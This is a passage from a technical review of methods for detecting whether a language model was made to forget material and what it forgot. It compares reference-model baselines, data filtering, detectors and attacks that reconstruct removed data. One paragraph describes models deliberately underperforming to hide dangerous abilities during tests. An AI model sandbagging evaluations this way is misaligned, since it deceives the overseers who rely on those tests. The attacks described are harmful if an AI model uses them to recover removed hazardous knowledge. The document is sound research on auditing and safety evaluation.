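Researchers already use reference models to find suspiciously high scores. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) tests for *contamination*, which it defines as an inflated benchmark score that doesn't carry over to similar questions. It compares a model's score on a benchmark $D$ with its score on a similar benchmark $D_{\text{ref}}$, such as newly written questions of the same kind.

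The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so 20 reference models and a random guesser establish which scores correspond. Let $F_D(x)$ be the share of reference models that score $x$ or less on $D$. The expected score and the excess are

$$H=F_D^{-1}\circ F_{D_{\text{ref}}},\qquad \delta=S_D(M)-H\big(S_{D_{\text{ref}}}(M)\big),$$

where $S$ is the score of the examined model $M$. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Reference models at that level typically get 37% on the original benchmark, but this one gets 72%, an excess of 35 points.

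ConStat tests whether an excess is real by repeating the calculation many times on random resamples of both the questions and the reference models. The p-value therefore accounts for the choice of reference models, which a standard error based only on the number of questions would leave out.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 versions of two models that they had deliberately contaminated. With newly written questions as the reference benchmark, it detected contamination in all but one, where contamination had raised the score by only about 5 points. Its estimates of the score increases were also close to the true values. These are good results for a black-box method, although the test's developers chose how to contaminate the models.

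An investigator could use the same calculation to look for removals, taking virology questions as $D$ and the other subjects as $D_{\text{ref}}$ and checking for a strongly negative $\delta$. The deliberate contamination tests are only an indirect guide to how well this would work, because scores on new questions of the same kind predict a score much better than scores on other subjects do. When Dekoninck and colleagues used a different benchmark as the reference, the small model Phi-2 showed an excess of 36 points in mathematics. They suspect that its training favoured written reasoning, which only one of the benchmarks allowed.

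No published experiment appears to have run this comparison on an unlearned model. A first test would not require new unlearning, because Li and colleagues released an RMU version of Zephyr. The leaderboard data that Takayama and Shimizu used include thousands of possible reference models. Treating each model that has not undergone unlearning in turn as the suspect would show how often the method raises a false alarm.

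### What spoils the baseline

The most obvious problem is differences in training data. A model may be weak in a subject because its developer neglected that subject or filtered it out of the training data, and the residual would be the same if the model had learned the subject and then had it removed.

**Differences in testing** can look like differences in knowledge. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite scores on the same benchmark that shifted by more than 5 points when only the testing software changed, and by 1 to 3 points between repeated runs. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards. One leaderboard recorded whether each answer was right, and the other recorded the probability of the right answer. The first generally gave higher ability estimates. Differences remained even after they converted the probabilities into right and wrong answers, and these differences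 varied by model and subject. An investigator should therefore test all the models directly instead of collecting published scores.

Contaminated reference models raise the expected score. This makes ConStat less likely to flag a model as contaminated, but in a search for removals it makes a model from which nothing was removed look as if it has lost something. ConStat's method of testing each reference model against the others and dropping any that appear contaminated could help.

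**Reference models with the same gap** make a removal harder to detect. Suppose 20 untouched references average 60% in a subject with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the unlearned model scores 25%, giving a $z$ of −7. If two of the 20 had also lost the subject and scored 25%, the average would fall, the spread would more than double, and $z$ would shrink to −2.7. With five such references, it would be −1.6. Using medians would limit the effect of a few such models, but not of a majority, so if most developers removed the same hazardous subject, a model without it would look normal.

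Related reference models provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a four-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models regardless of who made them. If the errors of any two references had a correlation of 0.3, 20 references would give an estimate of the expected score only about as precise as one from three independent references.

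Some relationships between models may be hidden. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but found that the two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. A close relative that never underwent the unlearning would be the best reference, since it could almost replace the missing original. But a model *distilled* from the unlearned one (trained on its outputs) might have the same gap, so comparing the two might not reveal it.

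### When the judge is the reference model

Mou and colleagues did not use their GPT-4 judge on unlearned models that had forgotten facts about real celebrities, because GPT-4 could have drawn on its own knowledge of those celebrities. That would have biased their test of what the text alone reveals. For an investigator, though, that knowledge would be useful, because GPT-4 would be serving as a reference model from another family.

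Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured a similar advantage when they asked GPT-5.5 to predict benchmark scores. Seeing the names of the models and benchmarks let GPT-5.5 use what it already knew about them, which lowered its median error from 4.70 points to 3.50.

A single stronger model such as GPT-4 would be a poor baseline for Llama-2-7B, the model used in FUMA. GPT-4 can recall many facts about celebrities that Llama-2-7B never learned, so the comparison would flag many gaps that unlearning didn't cause. The investigator would need models of similar ability to estimate which facts Llama-2-7B should be able to recall.

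Even then, the forgotten material might be too small to detect. RWKU has only about 14 questions on each celebrity. If the model's expected accuracy were 60%, its accuracy on one person would have to be roughly 45 points lower for that person to stand out among 200. A drop that large could occur if the model had forgotten everything about a celebrity, but Mou and colleagues usually removed a single fact. Even if we knew from the references that the model should answer each question correctly 98% of the time, it would miss about 58 of RWKU's 2,878 questions by chance, and the forgotten fact would add only one more error.

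Comparison with other model families can only reveal the loss of knowledge that those families share. It can't show that a model was made to forget Jaime Vasquez, one of the invented authors in TOFU, because the other families were not trained on any of them. Their expected score is as low for Vasquez as for the 199 authors the unlearned model still knows. The comparison fails for the same reason when the forgotten person is a patient in the records of a private clinical assistant.

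## Other explanations for a gap in knowledge

Comparing a model with other model families can show that it is unexpectedly weak in virology, but unlearning is only one possible cause. To conclude that someone removed the subject, an investigator needs an observation that is likely after unlearning and unlikely otherwise.

### Facts the model never learned

A fact may be missing because it was rare in the training data, or because it became public after the developer collected the data. If rarity is the cause, the model should do about as badly on equally rare facts in other subjects, and other model families should miss many of the same facts. If the date is the cause, accuracy should fall for facts that became public after about the same date in every subject.

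An investigator who suspects that a developer removed a model's knowledge of a minor novelist could ask it about 20 other novelists with equally short encyclopedia entries. If it answers correctly about 19 of them, rarity is a poor explanation for the gap. TOFU is ideal for this comparison because it has 20 questions about every author. Rarity can't explain why a model answers correctly about the other 199 authors but not Vasquez, though the developer may never have included Vasquez in the training data.

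Distinguishing a forgotten person from one the model never saw is much harder. *SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that Berta and Cerquitelli entered. The organisers trained small Llama models on biographies of fictional actors and then applied one of five unlearning methods, without telling the entrants which. Of the actors, 64% were retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never used. Assigning labels at random in these proportions would give each group an F1 score equal to its share, for an average of (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.20)/3, or 0.333. The best entry scored 0.343 on the smaller model and 0.356 on the larger one.

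Savelli and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between forgotten and never-seen material. Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026), in *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, reach the same conclusion from the models' internal activations. But their classifier did no better on the actors that the models were supposed to know. On the smaller models, its precision for retained actors was 0.64 and its recall 0.66, about what random labels would give. The entries may have failed because the classifiers were weak or the models had learned the biographies poorly, so the competition is limited evidence that forgotten material resembles material the model never saw.

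### Training data that the developer filtered

Developers can filter out text on a subject before training, so the model never learns it. Filtering is the hardest alternative to rule out because it is as deliberate as unlearning and may target the same subject. *Position* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for methods whose results match retraining. By that standard, successful unlearning would leave the same kind of model as filtering.

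*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from papers related to biological threats. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase that used more scientific and instructional text. Their weak filter worked the same way in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checked the suspect documents, which reduced the share of documents removed from that phase to 4.96%.

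The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first two columns use biology questions from WMDP. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all four options, while in the separate format, the researchers compute the probability of each answer without showing the model the others. Guessing scores 25% in both. The last column shows results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage.

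| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, separate answers | MMLU | Final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 |

The size of the gap depends on the format. The strong filter removed about 42% of the model's advantage over guessing in the multiple-choice format and all of it in the other format. One reason is that a model can exploit clues in the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Three larger models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone, and the multiple-choice column excludes those questions. An investigator who used the full set and expected a model without the knowledge to score 25% could miss a real gap.

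Another reason for caution is that the final-word scores differ by 7 points between two models trained on mostly the same text, which is nearly as much as the strong filter lowered the multiple-choice biology score. Differences of several points can evidently arise on subjects that nobody meant to change.

A filter can also damage neighbouring knowledge. The blocklist includes ordinary laboratory terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, the blocklist flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Damage around a subject, like the knowledge holes that Ko and colleagues found, could therefore come from an imprecise filter.

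In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered more precisely, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their method stops the model from learning to predict the marked tokens, and one version also replaces those tokens with a placeholder. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. Filtering can therefore produce a sharply bounded gap, so such a gap does not prove unlearning either.

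Incoherent text about a single subject is also weaker evidence of unlearning than it first appears, because filtering the training data can produce it too. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, the answers were about four times less coherent and relevant than those of the unfiltered model, and ten times less often correct. Filtering hardly affected answers to general instructions. These models are small, and a larger one might give fluent wrong answers instead.

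### What developers disclose about filtering

An investigator can seldom look up whether a developer filtered the data. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The article also mentions hints of filtering for GPT-4o. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such matters. O'Brien and colleagues list several developers that mention filtering, but none specifies exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

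In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, erasing a third of the advantage over guessing, with no significant drop on the other tests. Stricter filtering mainly reduced the models' knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The researchers do not say whether Anthropic filters the data for its released models this way. If it does, a 2.9-point drop would be hard to detect from outside, because differences between model families are often larger.

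In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most frontier laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work. So if a recent model has a gap in its knowledge of hazardous biology, filtering is probably a more likely cause than unlearning. This inference doesn't extend to a gap about a single celebrity, because a filter for weapons knowledge wouldn't be designed to remove that person's name.

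### Filtered and unlearned models near the gap

The best direct comparison also comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who applied *circuit breaking* to their unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method disrupts activations. It trains adapters to make the activations for forget-set text orthogonal to the original ones while keeping those for retain-set text the same.

| Test on hazardous biology | Filtered model | Circuit-broken model |
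|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Worse than the unfiltered model | Worse still |
| Separate answers | About chance | Slightly above the filtered model |
| A passage containing the answer comes with the question | Answers well | Often still fails |
| After further training on Wikipedia text | No change | Knowledge quickly returns |
| After further training on biothreat papers | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Recovers much sooner |

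An outsider might be able to tell which model was which from the passage test, but not from the scores in the first two rows. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when the abstract supplied them. The circuit-broken models tended to fail even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking had damaged their processing of the subject.

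An outsider with only text access, who doesn't know the removed fact, could write a paragraph in which Vasquez was born in an imaginary town, then ask the model where Vasquez was born. A model that had never encountered Vasquez should copy the town from the paragraph, but one whose activations break down whenever Vasquez comes up should fail to. The test may not work on models unlearned with NPO or DPO, which O'Brien and colleagues did not compare. A model that refuses because of safety training would also fail it.

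Someone with the weights can train the model further. If the missing facts return after training on Wikipedia text that doesn't contain them, they must have been in the weights already. In a more direct test in 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on others, according to the summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Training on the missing facts themselves is less informative because any model can learn them that way, though the speed of learning may still help tell an unlearned model from a filtered one. Rathi and Radford found filtered models ten times as resistant to such training as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

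A developer can also combine data filtering with circuit breaking, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Filtered models can still use information from a supplied passage, and circuit breaking compensates for this. The combined model fails the passage test and learns little about the subject from further training. An outsider who saw it fail might correctly conclude that someone had intervened but wrongly suppose that the model once knew the subject.

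### Refusals, side effects and deliberate underperformance

Safety training usually leaves the knowledge in place. A model that declines to discuss a virus may still choose the right answers in a multiple-choice test, as Gu and colleagues' "I don't know" model did. With access to the weights, an investigator can suppress the direction in the activations that controls refusal and see whether the answers return. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* suggests that refusal and unlearning are largely separate mechanisms, though the evidence comes mainly from one model. But a refusal doesn't prove that the model has the knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

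**Fine-tuning on other material** can cause unintended forgetting. O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions. MMLU scores fell by 2.1 and 3.2 points, while scores on the final-word test rose by 9.7 and 7.6. This pattern of small losses across many subjects and gains elsewhere fits a side effect. Unlearning is also a kind of fine-tuning, so the main difference is how strongly the loss concentrates on one subject. For many open-weight models, the developer also publishes the version from before fine-tuning, which allows a direct comparison.

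A model may also **underperform on purpose**, for example because it has learned to hide dangerous abilities during tests. A score well below chance would be a warning sign, because the model would have to recognise the right answers to avoid them consistently. On 100 questions with four options, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average with a standard error of 4.3, so a score of 12 would be three standard errors below chance. However, unlearning by gradient ascent could also push the score below chance, and a model that deliberately scored 25 would appear to be guessing. A better sign is a score that rises when the questions no longer look like a test.

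### Detecting that unlearning took place

These tests examine one suspected gap, but an investigator could first run the detector from *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* on the model. Chen and colleagues gave the same prompts to an original model and its unlearned version, then trained a small neural network to tell their responses apart. The network uses either the text of the responses, which another model converts into a vector, or the tested model's activations just before it chooses each token.

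The table shows its accuracy on text from models unlearned with RMU, where guessing scores 50%. The figures for Zephyr and Qwen are from Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a leaderboard of published results.

| Model | Hazardous subjects (WMDP) | General exam (MMLU) | Everyday chat (UltraChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | – | 53.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 76.9 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
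| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |

The headline accuracy of over 90% on unrelated prompts doesn't hold for every model and method. On text from the RMU version of Zephyr, the detector's accuracy was close to chance. With NPO, which does more widespread damage, it was 99% to 100%. Using activations instead of text, Chen and colleagues generally detected RMU more than 90% of the time, even on unrelated prompts.

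The detector also needed training prompts both related and unrelated to the hazardous subjects. When it learned only from the related ones, its accuracy for Llama fell to 51.8% on the general exam and 55.2% on everyday chat.

Results on unfamiliar models are less clear. Chen and colleagues report strong generalisation when a detector is trained on one model's activations and tested on another's, but detectors trained on Llama-3.1-8B transferred poorly. The experiments also cover only RMU and NPO, and every model had forgotten material from WMDP, so we can't assume the detector would recognise a model that had forgotten Vasquez.

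The detector learned to separate original models from their unlearned versions, so it might respond to any further training, including ordinary fine-tuning. Ruling this out would require testing it on models fine-tuned for other purposes or trained on filtered data.

Correctly detecting that a model has been unlearned does not identify what it was made to forget. Chen and colleagues' detector can recognise an unlearned Yi-34B from its answer to a question about clustering algorithms, a topic unrelated to biological weapons. The researchers also used measures such as entropy to decide, with more than 70% accuracy, whether a given prompt concerned removed material, but this requires the investigator to already have the right prompt.

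### When unlearning is rare

The probability that a gap comes from unlearning depends heavily on how common unlearning is. Suppose an investigator examines 1,000 models, with the following invented figures:

- Developers have unlearned a subject from 2% of them, or 20 models.
- The investigator's tests find the removed subject in 80% of those, which gives 16 real removals.
- The tests also find one innocent gap in 20% of all models, whether unlearned or not. That gives 200 innocent gaps, 4 of them in unlearned models.

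The investigator has 216 apparent gaps, of which only 16, or 7.4%, come from unlearning. Although the tests seem reasonably accurate, most of the gaps come from models that were never unlearned, because those models are much more common.

Now suppose the investigator keeps only gaps in models that a detector flags as unlearned. If the detector is right with probability $a$ on both unlearned and other models, and its errors are unrelated to the gaps, then

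$$P(\text{removal}\mid\text{gap, flagged})=\frac{16a}{16a+4a+196(1-a)}.$$

The first term in the denominator counts real removals. The second counts gaps with other causes in unlearned models, and the third counts gaps in models that the detector wrongly flagged as unlearned. The table applies the formula to several of the accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured, although results could be worse for an unfamiliar model.

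| Detector accuracy | Measured on | Chance that a gap is the removed subject |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 7% |
| 54% | Zephyr-7B, RMU, text | 9% |
| 79% | Llama-3.1-8B, RMU, text | 22% |
| 96% | Yi-34B, RMU, text | 57% |
| 99% | Zephyr-7B, NPO, text | 73% |

A good detector greatly raises the probability that unlearning caused a gap, but even a perfect one would raise it only to 80%. Four of the 20 gaps in unlearned models would still have other causes, and the detector wouldn't show which ones.

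The prior also depends on the subject. If developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for 30% of models and unlearned it from 2%, a gap there would be 15 times as likely to come from filtering as from unlearning, assuming both kinds of gap are equally easy to find. A detector for unlearning could help only if it didn't also flag filtered models.

Testing the gap itself can be as useful as running a detector. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model fails the passage test on 80% of removed subjects but on only 5% of innocent gaps. Of the original 216 gaps, about 13 removals and 10 innocent gaps would fail, so a failure would raise the probability of removal from 7% to 56% without any detector, about as much as the 96% detector does. If that detector also flagged the model, a gap that failed the passage test would have about a 95% chance of being the removed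 subject.

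## How narrowly the methods locate the target

A hit rate means little without the number of candidates. Choosing the right one of ten image classes is much easier than choosing the right one of 2,878 questions, so percentages from the two tests are not comparable. A fairer measure is the number of times a result halves the list of possibilities, with each halving counted as one *bit*.

### Measuring a guess in bits

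If $N$ candidates are equally likely and a method always picks the right one, the investigator gains $\log_2 N$ bits. That is 3.3 bits for ten image classes, 7.8 for the 223 names that Targeted Active Search tried on TOFU, and 9.1 for its 552 ordered pairs of companies on PISTOL. A method that sometimes errs gives less, because the investigator doesn't know which guesses are wrong. If it is right with probability $p$ and spreads its errors evenly over the other candidates, the gain is

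$$I=\log_2 N+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{N-1}.$$

One search by Mou and colleagues first picks likely people and then picks questions about them. It chooses from 2,878 questions, and identifying one of them takes 11.5 bits. About 7.6 of those bits identify the person among 200, and the rest identify one of roughly 14 questions about that person. The search was right for 90% of models. Uncertainty about whether a given guess is correct removes 0.5 bits, and uncertainty about which question is correct when the guess is wrong removes another 1.1, which leaves 9.9 bits.

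That figure is approximate, partly because Mou and colleagues don't report what the misses were. If every miss had been a question about the right person, the gain would be 10.6 bits. The 90% hit rate also comes from only 30 models, 27 of which were hits, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%, which corresponds to a gain of 7.7 to 10.9 bits.

The formula also assumes that the investigator starts with no suspicions. Someone who already thought there was a one in four chance that a developer had removed virology would gain only two bits from confirming it, however many other subjects were on the list. Adding implausible subjects to the list raises $\log_2 N$ without improving the attack.

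Targeted Active Search's perfect scores raise a different problem, because Au and colleagues used only one target per benchmark. A program that always answered "Jaime Vasquez" would match its score on TOFU while providing no information. The search doesn't work that way, so 7.8 bits is a reasonable guess at how much information it provides, but the experiment shows only that the amount could be that high.

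For the image classifiers, Zheng and colleagues report the share of classes labelled correctly, which can be converted to bits only when it is 100%. Their white-box inversion with the threshold criterion scored 92.5% on models unlearned with negative gradient, an average of 0.75 mistakes per model. If every mistake was a failure to flag the deleted class, the attack found that class in only 25% of models. If the mistakes were false alarms concentrated in a few models, it found the class far more often.

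### A yes-or-no test on text alone

In a newer and narrower experiment, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested whether the text of a model's reply shows that a question was in the forget set. They included a control that the other experiments lack, copies of the forgotten TOFU questions with the author replaced by an invented one who appears nowhere in the training data. They scored every reply for signs of abnormality, such as repeated phrases or similarity to a hundred ways of saying "I don't know", and took the highest score.

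The control is a model retrained without the forget set. It was trained on neither author, so its replies about both should look equally odd. At all three model sizes they did, with an area under the ROC curve statistically indistinguishable from 0.5. For eleven unlearning methods, the area differed from 0.5 by between 0.10 and 0.37. For several of these methods the difference was reversed, with the forgotten questions getting the more normal replies, so an attacker would have to know which direction to expect.

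A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, these results correspond to between 0.01 and 0.25 bits per question. A score tailored to the unlearning method can give more. After gradient difference, repetition alone separated the two groups with an area under the ROC curve above 0.97, or more than half a bit.

Combining the weak evidence from twenty independent questions about one author would raise an area of 0.60 to about 0.87. But replies about the same author are unlikely to be independent, and Tiwary and colleagues did not try to rank authors this way.

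### The results on one scale

In this table, "up to" marks scores that come from one repeated target.

| Method | Access | Target | Candidates and their origin | Success | Bits | What the investigator had to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion of an image classifier, after fine-tuning | weights | class | 10, the model's own outputs | no mistakes | 3.3 | that a class was removed |
| The same with a genetic algorithm | probabilities | class | 10, the model's own outputs | 79% of classes labelled correctly | unclear | that a class was removed |
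| Targeted Active Search, DUSK | text | person | 71, from retained prompts | 100% | up to 6.1 | retained prompts that mention the target |
| Targeted Active Search, TOFU | text | person | 223, from retained prompts | 100% | up to 7.8 | the same |
| Targeted Active Search, PISTOL | text | ordered pair of companies | 552, from retained prompts | 100% | up to 9.1 | the same |
| Gradient ratio | weights | question | 1,000, from the benchmarks | 98% | 9.6 | which weights form the adapter, and the question's wording |
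| Gradient ratio, person then question | weights | question | 2,878, from RWKU | 90% | 9.9 | the same |
| Gradients outside the adapter | weights | question | 5, from the benchmarks | 33% | 0.06 | the question's wording |
| GPT-4 reads the answers | text | question | 5, from TOFU | 22.5% | 0.003 | the question's wording |
| Abnormality of the reply | text | question | 2, forgotten or invented author | area 0.60–0.87 | 0.01–0.25 | the question's wording |

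The white-box results for single questions differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on whether the investigator can identify the adapter. The two rows cover lists of different lengths, but that explains little of the difference, since even a perfect attack on the five-question list would give 2.3 bits. For a merged model, 0.06 bits is probably the better estimate.

Some of the bits can also come from prior knowledge. An investigator who had already identified Vasquez by counting the retained questions about each author would learn nothing more by querying the model.

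### When the target is not on the list

Every high score in the table comes from a test in which the true target was among the candidates. Mou and colleagues' attack ranks whatever questions it receives, so it would still put one at the top if the forgotten question were not on the list. The first stage of their longer search keeps three people even if none of them is the right one.

A minimum score could prevent such false identifications, but setting one requires knowing how high the top score usually is when the target is absent. Mou and colleagues could measure this without training new models, by deleting the forgotten question from each list and ranking the rest, but they don't report doing so.

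Targeted Active Search also names at least one candidate in every case. Its last step is a partial safeguard because it keeps only the reconstructed questions that draw a strong refusal. For a model that answers everything fluently, the search would therefore return a name with no questions, which should make an investigator doubt the name. The safeguard would fail if the target were missing from the list and the model also refused questions about the target's neighbours, as happened on PISTOL. The search would then probably return a neighbour, with refused questions to support it.

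For image classifiers, the list is complete as long as the developer leaves the deleted class's output in place. The remaining risk is a false positive on a classifier from which nobody removed anything. Zheng and colleagues' entropy criterion always labels one of its two clusters forgotten, so it would flag at least one class in any model. The threshold criterion usually would too if $\alpha=1$, since the lowest of ten slightly different confidences is nearly always more than one standard deviation below the average. They inverted an original classifier and found that its confidence was as high on the synthetic inputs as on real pictures, so a fixed cut-off might have flagged nothing, but they give no attack scores for that model.

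Suppose the list contains the target with probability $c$, the method finds a listed target with probability $p$, and it names somebody with probability $a$ when the target is absent. If it always names somebody when the target is present, the chance that a name is correct is

$$\frac{cp}{c+(1-c)a}.$$

With $c=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, a method that always returns a name ($a=1$) is right 45% of the time. If it returned no name for nine out of ten lists without the target ($a=0.1$), 82% of the names it did return would be right. None of the studies in the table measured $a$ for a search through a list.

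The closest evidence comes from yes-or-no tests. Tiwary and colleagues' control shows that their score doesn't separate forgotten from invented authors when the model never learned about either. Tang and colleagues' attack on single pictures also found almost nothing in retrained classifiers. Neither result shows how often a search through hundreds of candidates would pick one that wasn't forgotten, because a chance match is more likely in a long list.

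### Near misses, wide boundaries and wrong counts

An investigator can find the right area but choose the wrong target within it. The clearest recorded case is the exhaustive search on PISTOL, which failed in what looks like one of nine combinations of model and unlearning method. Au and colleagues report that the search's mean reciprocal rank, which scores first place as 1 and second place as 1/2, averaged 0.972. That is consistent with eight perfect results and one of 0.75, which would happen if the search ranked one company first and its partner second. Correctly naming one of the 24 companies provides 4.6 bits of information, half as much as naming the full pair. There is no comparable evidence for domains. An investigator might correctly infer that a developer removed something in biology but choose genetics instead of virology, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

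A method can also find the correct target but draw too wide a boundary around it, as Targeted Active Search did on TOFU. Only 58% of its reconstructed questions matched the forget set, even by a loose standard. Au and colleagues also describe a stricter judge, which counts a match only when the fact is the same, but their main results use the looser one.

Identifying exactly which questions about a person were forgotten can take more information than identifying the person. Au and colleagues divided each target's questions between the forget and retain sets. Their recall figures on TOFU fit multiples of one-seventh, so the developer's list probably contained seven questions. There are 77,520 ways to choose seven of the 20 questions about Vasquez, so identifying the right set takes 16.2 bits, twice as many as identifying the name. Suppose the attack returns 11 of the 20 questions, including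 six of the seven forgotten ones, which is close to its average performance. Even an investigator who knew those counts would have 4,158 possible sets left, a gain of only 4.2 of the 16.2 bits.

Mou and colleagues' results provide little evidence about how well the attack finds the target's boundaries, because the target was usually a single question. When they removed up to 20 questions about one author, they still scored the attack on finding one chosen question rather than the whole set.

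The third error is getting the number of targets wrong, as Targeted Active Search did in 10 of its 36 runs with two forgotten people. Identifying both names out of 223 provides 14.6 bits of information, while finding only one of them provides 6.8. The evidence on language models covers at most two forgotten people, but Zheng and colleagues tested image classifiers with well over two deleted classes, and inversion became unreliable as the number grew.

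### Untested combinations

Nobody appears to have tested whether an investigator with one unlearned language model can say what it was made to forget without a list of candidates. Rager and colleagues' crawler could produce such open-ended guesses, but they used it on models with ordinary refusals rather than on unlearned models.

An attacker who has both the original and unlearned models can already work without a list. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that starts with the embedding layer, which stores a vector for every token. The attack builds sentences step by step from tokens whose vectors changed during unlearning, keeping sentences that the original model scores as fluent but that are much less probable under the unlearned model. On Llama-2-13B, it reproduced 92% to 96% of the removed TOFU samples word for word, depending on the unlearning method.

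A whole sentence contains far more information than a choice from a list. If a model without the data needed three bits per token to predict a 20-token answer, reproducing that answer would convey 60 bits. But both steps of the attack subtract one model from the other, so neither works in the single-model setting. The first step would also find no tokens if the unlearning method left the embedding layer unchanged, as LUNAR does. The attack also uses information about the count, because the researchers set the number of sequences to look for at 1.5 times the size of the batch being unlearned.

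No study has measured how often an investigator can name a removed domain, although RMU's failures clustered around virology in Ko and colleagues' search. Choosing correctly among MMLU's 57 subjects would provide 5.8 bits of information. A proper test would need several models with different subjects removed, so that always answering "virology" would not succeed. Li and colleagues have already removed law and physics from Zephyr, as well as hazardous knowledge, so their work could be a starting point.

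Researchers have also not tested white-box identification on language models whose developers changed the weights directly, without an adapter. Tiwary and colleagues probably changed their models this way, since they list no adapters among their training settings, but their attacker sees only text. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the largest model Au and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues' detector worked on the 34-billion-parameter Yi, but it determines only whether someone has unlearned the model.
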